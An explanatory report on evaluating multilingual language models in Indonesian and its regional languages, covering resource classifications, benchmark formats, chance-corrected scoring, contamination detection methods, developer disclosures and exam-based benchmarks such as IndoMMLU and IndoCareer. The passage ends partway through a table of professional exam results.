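# Evaluating multilingual language models on regional and low-resource languages

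## The languages, the tests and how scores are read

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Companies sell their models as multilingual, but most benchmarks began as English questions and were later translated. A score on such a test may be a poor guide to how well a model handles Indonesian, let alone Javanese or Madurese, or facts that are widely known in one Indonesian province but not in the next.

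### One national language and seven hundred others

*One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 273 million people live on Indonesia's 17,508 islands and speak more than 700 languages, a tenth of the world's total. Only Papua New Guinea has more. The education ministry counted 718, excluding dialects, after mapping 2,560 areas between 1991 and 2019, according to Databoks' *Indonesia has 718 regional languages*. ANTARA's *Kemendikbudristek validasi 718 bahasa daerah* puts the number of dialects at 778. The languages cluster in the east. Papua province has 326, while the Riau Islands have one, Malay.

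Indonesian is a standardised form of Malay, which had long been a trading language in the archipelago. A youth congress proclaimed it the unifying language in 1928, and schools, mass media and government have mainly used it since independence. The other languages are local languages, meaning languages of a region or an ethnic group. Many Indonesians speak both Indonesian and a local language, but parents increasingly use Indonesian with their children in the hope of better schooling and careers. Aji and colleagues list 440 local languages as endangered.

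Some local languages are nevertheless very large. Aji and Cohn (2025), in *LORAXBENCH*, give speaker numbers from a different database, and the two sets of figures do not always agree:

| Language | Speakers in millions, Aji and colleagues | Speakers in millions, Aji and Cohn |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 198 | no figure |
| Javanese | 84 | 91 |
| Sundanese | 34 | 32 |
| Madurese | 7 | 17 |
| Minangkabau | 6 | 8 |
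| Buginese | 6 | 4.3 |
| Balinese | 3 | 4.8 |

The Indonesian figure includes second-language speakers. Estimates for Madurese differ by more than a factor of two, so it would be unwise to rely on an exact number of speakers.

A language can have many speakers but little text for a model to learn from. Javanese and Italian have comparable numbers of speakers, but in late 2021 the Italian Wikipedia held more than 3 gigabytes of articles and the Javanese one less than 50 megabytes. In mC4, a large collection of web text for training models, Aji and colleagues found 0.6 million Javanese tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 6.3 trillion, or about one in ten million.

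Part of the reason is that people speak their local language but write in Indonesian, and news sites also publish in Indonesian. Nasrullah (2024), in *Revitalisasi Bahasa Daerah di Indonesia*, a policy brief for the national language agency, adds that schools confine local languages to set hours or extracurricular activities, and that social media and messaging apps mostly cater to national and global languages. Writing in local languages is also irregular. Many of them have no established spelling, so an Eastern Javanese speaker may write "there is" as *ana*, *ono* or *onok*. Vocabulary also varies by place ("not" is *ora* in central Java and *gak* in the east), and writers on social media mix languages within a sentence or even a word.

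This irregularity makes the shortage worse, because a program that gathers Javanese text from the web must first recognise it as Javanese. Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to put 29 simple sentences into several dialects and ran three language-identification programs on the results. The best of the three recognised 83% of the sentences in everyday Central Javanese and 55% of those in everyday Eastern Javanese. The sample is tiny, but the gap makes sense because the programs were trained on the Javanese Wikipedia, whose contributors write either the central dialect or the polite register. A collector who relies on such a program will miss much of the existing Eastern Javanese text.

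### Resource classes

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many speakers it has. (A labelled dataset is a collection of texts that people have marked with the right answers, such as whether a review is favourable.) The usual way of grading languages by their resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which opens by comparing two national languages, Dutch and Somali. Dutch has around 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language data to Somali's 2.

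Those are the two quantities behind the classification. Wikipedia pages stand in for unlabelled text, and entries in the two catalogues, one American and one European, stand in for labelled data. Plotting 2,485 languages on these axes gave Joshi and colleagues six groups:

| Class | Their name for it | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
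| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Indonesian, the national language, is in class 3 because it has plenty of text on the web but too little labelled data. Javanese, the country's largest regional language, has millions of speakers but has received very little attention from researchers, according to the same study. A single label such as "Indonesian languages" hides this difference.

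The classes are rough because a dataset counts as one unit whether it holds a hundred sentences or a million, and a Wikipedia page counts as a page however poor it is. They also date from 2020, and several of the Indonesian test sets discussed below appeared later, so the complaint about labelled data fits Indonesian less well than it did. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts 6,420 languages by speaker population and by vitality, meaning whether a language has institutional support, is stable, is endangered or has died out. This grid is useful alongside the resource classes because a language can be safe in daily life but almost absent from the web.

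### Four formats

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, 2023) includes a tenth-grade civics question on which article of the 1945 constitution deals with ministers, with five article numbers as options.

How a tester gets a model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on whether the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) are public. Companies keep the weights of commercial models private, so the tester sends the question to the company's service and reads the letter that comes back. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a multilingual trivia test with four options per question, uses the second method.

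The scoring method can strongly affect the measured gap between languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested small models trained on the same content, some only in English and some only in Spanish, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, English led by 5.3 points, or by 8 points after they adjusted for the length of the options in tokens. When the models had to write out the answer, English scored 33.1 and Spanish 33.2. Both scores fell by at least half in the written test, and a harder test can hide a real difference. Even so, a five-point gap between two languages under probability scoring is weak evidence that the model knows less in one of them.

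In sentence completion, the model gets an opening and a few possible continuations. In Aji and Cohn's example, "It is raining" goes with "it is wet outside". A common variant gives an event and two possible causes or effects. In practice, this is multiple choice without lettered answers, because the tester can join the opening to each continuation and see which combined text the model assigns the highest probability.

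Open-answer questions give the model no options to choose from. Some come with a passage containing the answer, while others require the model to rely on what it learned in training. Guessing rarely works, but the answers are harder to grade. Aji and Cohn count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer, and they note that this may be too strict because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

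For translation tasks, a program measures how many sequences of characters and words the model's translation shares with a human one. The score often runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage of correct answers, so averaging it with accuracy is a mistake.

### Native, translated and adapted tests

A native benchmark is written in the language it tests. A translated benchmark is translated by people or machines from another language, usually English. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for Southeast Asian languages, labels each of its datasets as native or translated. Its Indonesian reading-comprehension questions are native, while people translated its Indonesian causal-reasoning questions from English.

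Even careful translators can leave translationese, unnatural wording that survives from the original and can make a translated question differ from anything a native speaker would write. Another risk is contamination, the presence of test questions, or translations of them, in a model's training data. Any translation of an old, well-known English test carries this risk.

Adaptation lies between the two. Susanto and colleagues adapted an English test of whether models follow instructions. They dropped instructions about capital letters, because scripts such as Thai and Tamil have none, and replaced requirements about how often letters appear with requirements about how often numbers appear. The questions are still translations, but someone has checked that each makes sense in its new setting.

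The same test can be native in one language and translated in another. Aji and Cohn had professionals translate Indonesian datasets into local languages, so their material is largely native for Indonesian but translated for Javanese, although the Javanese version never passed through English. The benchmark is also parallel, meaning that every language has the same questions, so scores can be compared question by question.

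### Why raw accuracy misleads

A model that scores 50% on a test with two options per question has done no better than a coin. With five options, 50% is a respectable result. The standard remedy, which *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) states for tasks with differing numbers of options, is to subtract the chance level and stretch what remains:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Multiplying this by 100 gives a score of 0 for pure guessing and 100 for answering every question correctly. On a three-option test, 50% accuracy becomes (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25, or 25.

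| Options per question | Chance | 50% correct becomes | Raw score needed for a corrected 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3 | 43.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 37.5 | 40% |

Deducting points for wrong answers, as some school tests do, gives the same score. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, awards one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. A model with accuracy a therefore averages a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) points per question, which simplifies to (ak − 1)/(k − 1). Dividing top and bottom by k gives the formula above.

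Correcting for chance is slightly more complicated when a test mixes questions with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026) corrects each question separately and then averages the results. For example, if a test has one two-option question and one five-option question, and a model gets only the five-option one right, the corrected scores are −1 and 1, which average to 0. Correcting the overall score instead, with 50% correct and an average chance level of 35%, gives about 0.23. Both procedures are valid, but readers need to know which one was used.

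Correcting for guessing matters in the Indonesian exams that Koto and colleagues collected, because the score expected from chance varies by subject. Questions have three to five options, and random guessing would earn 21.9% in science and technology subjects but 26.6% in local languages and cultures. A model that scored 40% in both would have corrected scores of about 23 and 18. The raw scores would hide this gap and overstate how well the model did on local material relative to science and technology.

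The correction assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses blindly among all the options, but such a model can often rule some out. Aji and Cohn found a question about transport to the local market that offered a rocket as one of the answers. Suppose every question in a three-option test had one equally implausible option. A model with no local knowledge could discard it, guess between the other two, and score 50%, which the formula turns into 25%. The correction also magnifies noise. On a two-option test, it doubles every difference between models' scores, including those due to chance.

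### Three claims

People who build regional benchmarks usually make several claims for them at once. It helps to examine each claim separately, because evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that English scores do not predict Indonesian ones. This matters in practice only if some models lose much more than others when moving from English to Indonesian, or if their ranking changes. If every model lost ten points, the English test would still rank them correctly, and anyone could subtract the ten points. Regional models such as SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI, which are open models that developers have trained further on the languages of one region, are the obvious candidates to change rank.

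A second claim is that Indonesian scores do not predict scores for local languages and provinces. This claim combines understanding a language with knowing a culture, and a model can do one without the other. Koto and colleagues point out that schools in West Sumatra teach Minangkabau culture in Indonesian, while pupils in West Java learn Sundanese language and culture together. A model could read Indonesian perfectly but know nothing about Minangkabau kinship, or know all about a Sundanese custom but fail to understand a question about it in Sundanese. The claim may be wrong about languages, since local languages typically share grammar and some vocabulary with Indonesian, and a model might use those similarities to understand them.

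The third claim is that translation does not supply local content. Koto and colleagues object that translated English tests contain translation errors, include nothing about the local culture, and cover locally irrelevant topics such as American law. Taken literally, the claim is hard to deny, because a question about American law is still about American law in any language. But it is an open question whether this changes anyone's conclusions about models. Many questions are culturally agnostic, such as one about the concentration of an acid. Others are culturally sensitive, meaning that annotators judge them to need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. If the models that do best on culturally agnostic questions also do best on culturally sensitive ones, a translated test could be a cheap and adequate substitute for a native one, despite what it leaves out. A translated test's proxy validity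 is the degree to which it leads to the same conclusions about models as a native test, and measuring it requires scores for the same models on both.

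## Surveys of existing benchmarks: which languages and tasks they cover

Few languages have both a native test and a translated one, and most have neither. The October 2026 version of *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

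### The audit's method

Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 are wholly or partly collections of existing datasets, so the same dataset can appear in several. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore count each pair of dataset and language only once. A maths test in eleven languages counts as eleven pairs, no matter how many collections include it. There are about 2,400 pairs in all.

The team found its benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and online repositories. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 to record, from each benchmark's paper, the languages and tasks covered, whether the questions were translated from another language, whether native speakers had annotated them, and whether the content was grounded in the local culture. For the last three, the model also had to supply a supporting passage and a confidence rating. People checked the entries against the papers and the datasets' pages. The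 figures for cultural grounding deserve less trust than those for languages and translation, because grounding is a matter of judgement and the other two are fairly easy to check.

The sample of 51 benchmarks is also small. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had surveyed about forty times as many. The sample also leans towards India, where most of the team works, with 15 benchmarks specifically for Indian languages. Two are Southeast Asian collections, SEA-HELM and BHASA, and none is devoted to Indonesia. The regional percentages therefore partly reflect where the team looked for benchmarks.

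### Families, scripts and regions

Indo-European languages make up 83 of the 219 languages in the audit. Atlantic-Congo is the second-largest group, with 39 languages, which are included almost entirely because of a few benchmarks devoted to Africa. Only 18 are Austronesian, though that family includes Indonesian, Javanese and most of Indonesia's other large languages, as well as languages of the Philippines, Malaysia and elsewhere. Latin script accounts for 118 languages, and Arabic script, the second most common, for 16. The Khmer, Burmese and Ethiopic scripts each appear in three benchmarks at most.

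Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages in the audit (62), followed by Europe (45) and South Asia (43). Europe and South Asia each average about 15 dataset–language pairs per language, compared with 9 in sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 2 in the Americas. The audit includes only 2 of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages. Southeast Asia has 18% of the world's languages but accounts for 211 pairs, or 9% of the total.

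One of the headline figures is wrong. Uppadhyay and colleagues write that 48 of the 219 languages, or 37%, appear in only one dataset, and give the share as 36% in the abstract. But 48 out of 219 is 22%. An April draft of the paper correctly reported that 48 languages (22%) appeared in a single dataset and 82 (37%) in a single benchmark. The second count is larger because a language can appear in several datasets within one benchmark. When the team later changed the text from benchmarks to datasets, it seems to have replaced the 82 with 48 but kept the 37%.

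The mistake affects the argument because the team uses the 36% figure to warn that one leaked dataset could invalidate all the evidence about a language. That risk applies to roughly one language in five, rather than over a third. Still, there are many languages for which nobody can check one result against another.

### Fewer kinds of task for smaller languages

The benchmarks cover many low-resource languages, but typically for only a few kinds of task. About 65% of the languages in the audit belong to classes 0 and 1, the two lowest in the classification by Joshi and colleagues, and only 5% belong to class 5, the highest. Uppadhyay and colleagues sort the datasets into 15 kinds of task. The median class 5 language has tests for 14 of them, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three.

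The kinds of task differ as well. Each column below shows how the pairs in one class divide among some of the tasks:

| Task | Class 5 (English, Spanish) | Class 3 (Indonesian) | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Sentiment and other classification | 8% | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| Maths and reasoning | 11% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Following instructions | 9% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
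| Coding | 8% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Safety | 7% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

More than half of the testing in class 0 is sentence translation and text classification. A model can often classify a review as favourable or unfavourable from a few words, so a good classification score is poor evidence that it could answer a question in the same language. Maths and reasoning make up 2% of the class 0 total, which is three or four pairs across all the class 0 languages in the audit.

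Safety tests are about as rare. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the total at roughly 25 pairs, but their own percentages imply about 100, and 25 is the number for class 5 alone. Under either total, hardly anyone has tested whether models refuse dangerous requests in the smaller languages.

### How much of it is translated

Of the dataset–language pairs, 56% use questions translated from English, 36% use questions first written in the language tested, and 8% use partly adapted ones. Translations make up a smaller share of the datasets themselves, at 85 of 242 (35%), while 128 are original. Each translated dataset adds more pairs because a team can easily translate an English test into thirty languages, while a team that writes its own questions usually covers only a few. The 56% figure is the relevant one for someone choosing a test in a given language.

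About 40% of the material for class 5 languages is native, compared with about 20% for class 0. So the languages with the fewest tests are also the most likely to have only translated ones. Benchmarks for Europe and East Asia rely most on translation. Those for sub-Saharan Africa rely on it least, because African researchers and volunteers have built their own datasets.

Native questions can still lack cultural content, for instance if their writers took simple facts from Wikipedia, and careful adaptation can add local content to a translated test. In practice, though, native questions usually have more local content than translated ones. Uppadhyay and colleagues find that the benchmarks with the most languages have the least local content, and that those with the most local content cover few languages. A single team would probably struggle to avoid this, because thirty languages would require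 thirty groups of local writers. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks come with information about the annotators' origins, ethnicity or education, so it is also hard to find out who wrote the existing questions.

### Two tests for leaked questions

Contamination of an original test can also affect scores on its translations. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three English test sets into other languages and trained two open models on the translations to show that contamination in one language can raise scores in another.

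Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) checked seven models for contamination with seven benchmarks. If a model assigns a higher probability to a test file with its questions in the published order than to shuffled copies, it has probably trained on the file. Almost every model showed signs of contamination with almost every benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues applied two other methods to seven open models to find out whether this also holds for newer benchmarks.

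*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents the first method, STAMP, which is designed for people about to publish a test. The creator has a language model reword every question several times, each time with a different watermark. As the model writes, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly raises the probability of the words on one of them. Readers don't notice the watermark. The creator publishes one version and keeps the others private.

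To check a model later, the creator measures its perplexity on every version. (Perplexity is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text.) For each question, the creator then calculates

d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

Since the keys are random, a model that has never trained on the test should show no consistent preference, and the differences should average out near zero. Training on the public version lowers its perplexity and makes d negative. A paired t-test shows whether the average is further below zero than chance would explain:

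t = average of d / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on a small model they trained on 6.7 billion tokens of text with four test sets mixed in. Each question appeared once, and each test set made up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP detected all four test sets and gave no false positives for models that had not trained on them.

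Uppadhyay and colleagues could not use STAMP as intended, because the benchmarks had been published long before without watermarks. Instead they had Qwen-3.5 397B write nine paraphrases of each question and looked for a gap between a model's performance on the original and on the paraphrases. Rastogi and colleagues advise against this, writing that STAMP is inapplicable to text already published and that models tend to favour machine-written text over human text regardless of what they trained on. On most of the benchmarks they checked, a simple program that only counts words could distinguish human originals from machine rewordings. A bias towards machine-written text would hide real leaks of benchmark questions into training data, because it would improve performance on the paraphrases. Clumsy paraphrases would have the opposite effect and create false alarms.

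The second method needs only a model's ordinary answers, so it also works on commercial models. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, start with 100 questions or texts from a dataset. Another model makes four variants of each by swapping words for synonyms. In their example, the original sentence is about a hotel chain "investing £35m in opening three new hotels", while in one variant the chain is spending the money to open them. The model under test then takes two kinds of quiz:

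1. The first quiz offers the four variants and "none of these", and asks which option comes word for word from the named dataset. No answer is correct except the last. The purpose is to find positions, such as B or D, that the model picks less than a fifth of the time.
2. The second quiz puts the original in one of those neglected positions. If the model now picks it often, it probably remembers the wording. The testers repeat the quiz for each neglected position.

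The maximum estimate of contamination is the best hit rate over all positions. The minimum is corrected for guessing, as exam scores can be, but with a chance level that is measured rather than assumed. Suppose a model picks position B 10% of the time in the first quiz and 40% of the time when the original is placed there. The maximum is 40%, and the minimum is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 33%.

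The audit gives these results, averaged over models and languages:

| Dataset | Content | Released | STAMP: share of model–language combinations flagged | Quiz: maximum recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | Nov 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| FLORES | Translation | June 2021 | 1.2% | not tested |
| MGSM | School maths | Oct 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | School maths, African languages | May 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
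| MILU | Knowledge, Indian languages | Nov 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| INCLUDE | Exam questions | Nov 2024 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge | Dec 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| IndicParam | Knowledge, Indian languages | Nov 2025 | 4.3% | 14.7% |

Uppadhyay and colleagues take 20% as the chance score on the quiz because it has five options. The true chance score is probably lower, because the original always appears in a position that the model tends not to select.

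PAWS-X and MGSM stand out on both methods and are probably contaminated. The low figures for new datasets are harder to interpret. Four of the seven models came out in December 2024 or earlier, so they had little or no chance to train on tests released in November and December 2024. IndicParam is a useful check because all three of its STAMP flags fell on models that were already out when it appeared in November 2025. Unless the questions had circulated earlier, those flags are false alarms, and a 5% significance threshold should produce about that many. The results are consistent with new tests being cleaner, but they would look much the same if the method failed to detect leaks.

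The methods also give conflicting results. On FLORES, Ahuja and colleagues' order test flagged all seven models, while STAMP flagged almost nothing. STAMP found no contamination on MILU, yet the models picked out the original wording of MILU's English questions 38% of the time.

### Why detection is weaker in small languages

Both methods rely on a second language model to write the paraphrases or variants, and that model is worse at small languages too. In STAMP, a paraphrase that changes the meaning adds noise to the comparison. Watermarks are also weaker in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens, because the watermark is applied to tokens.

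The quiz has a similar weakness, because its variants can be nearly identical to the originals. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's variants differed from the originals by 48% in the English part of Global MMLU, but by only 6% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM. In eight of the quiz's 85 dataset–language combinations, the variants were so close to the originals that a model would have scored near chance even if it had memorised the whole test. Errors in the variants can also raise scores, since a misspelt variant is easy to rule out.

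Recognition was lower outside English wherever the audit allows a comparison. For example, it was 46% in English and 15% in other languages for AfriMGSM, and 48% and 30% for PAWS-X. This could be because English tests leak more or because the quiz works badly in other languages, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Another experiment showed that these numbers are rough. AfriMGSM and MGSM have the same English questions, so the team gave models 100 of them under each benchmark's name. Changing only the name changed recognition by 1 percentage point for one model and by 23 for another. A clean result for a Javanese or Buginese test would therefore mean little until a fluent speaker had checked the paraphrases.

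### What developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues also read the technical reports, model cards and announcements for 23 models released between 2024 and early 2026, of which 15 are open and 8 commercial. They gave one point for each of five disclosures:

| Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|
| Languages in the training data | 60% of open models, no commercial ones |
| At least one multilingual test | 65% of all models |
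| Which languages the tests covered | 73% of open models, 12% of commercial ones |
| A named method for detecting contamination | 3 of 23 models |
| Contamination results | 3 of 23 models |

Open models averaged 2.47 points out of 5, and commercial models averaged 0.75. Only Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS have contamination results, and their developers all used techniques meant for English tests. Four of the 23 releases included any safety testing in languages other than English.

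Developers who report multilingual scores rarely use the same tests. The most popular are INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM. Each appears in only 4 of the 23 releases, so a buyer usually cannot compare two models on the same benchmark. MGSM is also one of the two datasets with the clearest signs of contamination. Native benchmarks for African and Indian languages hardly appear.

These figures measure only what companies disclose, and a company may test its models in Indonesian without publishing the results. In February 2026, a summit in New Delhi produced voluntary commitments for AI developers, including one to evaluate models in more languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome this commitment as a first of its kind but note that it is not binding, and they want companies to publish their results regularly. Almost all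 the releases in the audit predate the summit, so the audit cannot show whether the commitment has had any effect.

### Indonesia in the global suites

According to Aji and Cohn, the large international benchmarks typically include three of Indonesia's languages: Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. This is true even of suites as broad as Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages and language variants. Madurese is usually missing.

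For *NusaCrowd*, Indonesian researchers (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2022) collected 137 existing datasets, many of them previously scattered or undocumented, and persuaded the owners of 14 private ones to open them. The catalogue covers Indonesian and 18 other languages. Two of the 18, Tok Pisin and Tetun Dili, belong to neighbouring countries, and another two are Chinese languages. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and the search found datasets for about 16 besides Indonesian.

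The tasks in these datasets follow the worldwide pattern. In the language understanding test that Cahyawijaya and colleagues assembled from the catalogue, 18 of 26 datasets were about sentiment, and in their text generation test, 33 of 36 were about translation. Most of the material comes from social media and news, with little from medicine, law or education. These findings date from 2022, before exam and culture tests gave Indonesian itself a much wider range.

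### Nearly a thousand languages, mostly in word lists

The successor project, *SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024), catalogued 498 datasets covering 980 of Southeast Asia's 1,308 languages, or 75%. A model can currently be tested in far fewer of them, because more than 700 have only one or two datasets, typically a word list or unlabelled text, and neither can serve as a test without further work. Labelled data for sentiment exists in 22 languages, and for recognising names of people and places in 17.

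Lovenia and colleagues also examined 259 of the data subsets they used to evaluate models, and judged cultural relevance by where the text came from. About 70% lacked cultural relevance, often because the text was machine-translated from English. Around 20% came from local news, social media and similar sources, which may contain local knowledge by accident. The remaining 10% came from people who had set out to capture local culture. Source is a crude guide to content, since a local news site also covers foreign football. Still, the 10% is probably the best available estimate of how much of the region's testing was designed to involve local culture.

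Quality is just as hard to judge from a catalogue. Only 6% of SEACrowd's datasets come with detailed quality measures, such as how often two annotators agreed. An entry for Malay may cover only the standard language, and few datasets contain the mixture of languages that people in the region use every day. A catalogue organised by language also doesn't show which provinces its datasets cover. Questions in Indonesian about Minangkabau kinship and Jakarta's buses both count towards Indonesian, so counting Indonesian datasets can't show whether anyone has tested a model's knowledge of West Sumatra.

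Aji and Cohn searched SEACrowd's text datasets, excluding word lists and unlabelled text, and found nothing for Iban, Jambi Malay or for Sasak, which has 2.6 million speakers in West Nusa Tenggara. They found only translation or sentiment data for Batak Toba, Gorontalo, Musi and Betawi. Betawi, the local language of Jakarta, has 5.6 million speakers. Until Aji and Cohn included all seven languages in their own benchmark in 2025, a developer who wanted to test whether a model could answer questions in any of them would have had to write the test.

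## Tests taken from school and professional exams

Writing thousands of native questions is expensive, so several teams have built benchmarks from the exams that schools and professional bodies already write every year. The first for Indonesia was IndoMMLU, the 2023 collection by Koto and colleagues whose chance scores appear above. It is named after MMLU, a widely used English test made of exam questions on subjects such as American history and computer science.

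### How teachers assembled IndoMMLU

Koto and colleagues picked seven teachers from 70 applicants and asked them to search the web for exam questions with answer keys. The teachers recorded each question's web address, school level, class, options and correct answer, and skipped anything with an image. They also left out mathematics, because its questions are mostly symbols and other tests cover it. This took each teacher about five full days. The researchers then checked random questions against the original pages and removed duplicates.

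Of the questions, 30% come from primary school, 24% from junior high school, 32% from senior high school and 14% from university entrance exams. About a fifth of the questions test the Indonesian language. A further quarter (3,700 questions) covers nine local languages and cultures. These are included because local governments decide which local subject their schools teach.

*IndoMMLU* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues) reports 14,981 questions in 64 tasks, where a task is one subject at one school level, but the page for the released dataset lists 14,906 questions in 63 tasks. The extra task probably never existed, because the paper's list of subjects includes a university entrance exam in physics that is absent from its table of question counts. The 75 missing questions are harder to explain. Some of the paper's scores are impossible with its own counts. For example, it counts ten Banjarese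 questions but reports a score of 44.4% on them, which fits four correct answers out of nine. Koto and colleagues may therefore have tested the models on a slightly smaller set than the one they described.

### A question about an aunt

One question on Minangkabau culture is how an *anak pisang* and an *induak bako* are related. The question is in Indonesian, but Indonesian speakers don't normally use either term. *Anak* is Indonesian for "child" and *pisang* for "banana", so translating *anak pisang* literally doesn't reveal the relationship.

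The Minangkabau trace descent through the mother, so children belong to her lineage and have a separate relationship with their father's relatives, the *bako*. An *induak bako* is an aunt on the father's side, and her brother's children are her *anak pisang*. A model that reads Indonesian well but gets this relationship wrong almost certainly lacks the cultural knowledge.

A wrong answer in the Sundanese part is harder to interpret. One question is about *kawih*, a song set to a distinctive beat, and according to Koto and colleagues, some questions in the local-language subjects are written in the local language. A model could therefore answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't understand the language, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

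### The results of 2023

Koto and colleagues tested 24 models, and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored highest with 53.2%. Indonesian schools typically set the pass mark between 65 and 70, and the researchers used 65. At that mark, GPT-3.5 passed eight of nine general subjects at primary level, five of nine at junior high and two of nine at senior high. It failed all the university entrance exams. The paper's title says that models only pass primary school, which slightly understates the results, since GPT-3.5 also passed junior high science and social science.

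In the Indonesian language exams, GPT-3.5 scored nearly 90% in grade 1, dropped below 75% from grade 3 and failed from grade 7 onwards. It did much worse on the local subjects and passed none of them at any level:

| Subject | Questions | Primary | Junior high | Senior high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese | 1,157 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 37.9% |
| Javanese | 992 | 46.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Balinese | 471 | 32.2% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
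| Madurese | 295 | 41.0% | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Minangkabau culture | 199 | 38.0% | 52.2% | no exam |
| Makassarese | 186 | 33.7% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Lampungic | 147 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Banjarese | 144 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 28.6% |
| Dayak Ngaju | 109 | 31.1% | no exam | no exam |

Many of these cells are too small to support a comparison. The Minangkabau score for junior high comes from only 46 questions, and its margin of error of about 14 points either way is too wide to conclude that the model does better on the harder exam. The overall gap between Indonesian and the local subjects is much more reliable. GPT-3.5 averaged 62.2% on the Indonesian language and 39.3% on the local subjects, or 50 and 17 after correction for chance.

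The models could not be ranked on a single "local" ability either. mT0, an open model less than a tenth of GPT-3.5's size, had about the same average on the local subjects (39.6%). But it scored about ten points higher in Javanese and Sundanese, while GPT-3.5 scored higher in Dayak Ngaju, Banjarese and Minangkabau culture.

These results are dated because GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but IndoMMLU remained in use. NVIDIA, which hosts the regional model Sahabat-AI, lists the test among that model's evaluations. Two other exam collections show how later models have done.

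### IndoCareer and the professions

IndoMMLU contains no professional exams. *Cracking the Code* (Koto, 2025) filled that gap with IndoCareer, a set of 8,834 Indonesian questions for 22 professions, including midwives, pharmacists, tax accountants, police officers and fashion designers. The questions come from competency exams, certification exams and vocational schools. Koto left out engineering because its certification exams are generally in English.

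One question from the accountancy exam concerns Helen, an accountant who receives a fee of 50 million rupiah in March 2009 and another 100 million in July. The candidate must work out how much income tax to withhold each time. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows the Indonesian tax rules of 2009, but a translated American exam would not test them. Such questions can also become outdated, because a correct answer under old tax rules may be bad advice today.

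Koto found that 34% of a random sample of 300 questions needed Indonesian context of this kind. To see whether these were harder, Koto compared 100 questions that Llama 3.1 70B, the best open model tested, got wrong with 100 that it got right. Half of the wrong answers involved local context, compared with 22% of the right ones. Since the model got about 68.5% of all questions right, these shares imply an accuracy of roughly 49% on questions with local context and 77% on the rest. Calculation may explain some of that gap. Local context was common in insurance and finance, where questions often require calculation, and 43 of the wrong answers involved calculation, compared with 29 of the right ones.

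GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, did best overall with 72.3%. It reached the pass mark in 17 of the 22 professions and missed it in these five:

| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Certified financial planner | 70 | 49.8 |
| Certified management accountant | 75 | 61.4 |
| Certified public accountant | 75 | 67.8 |
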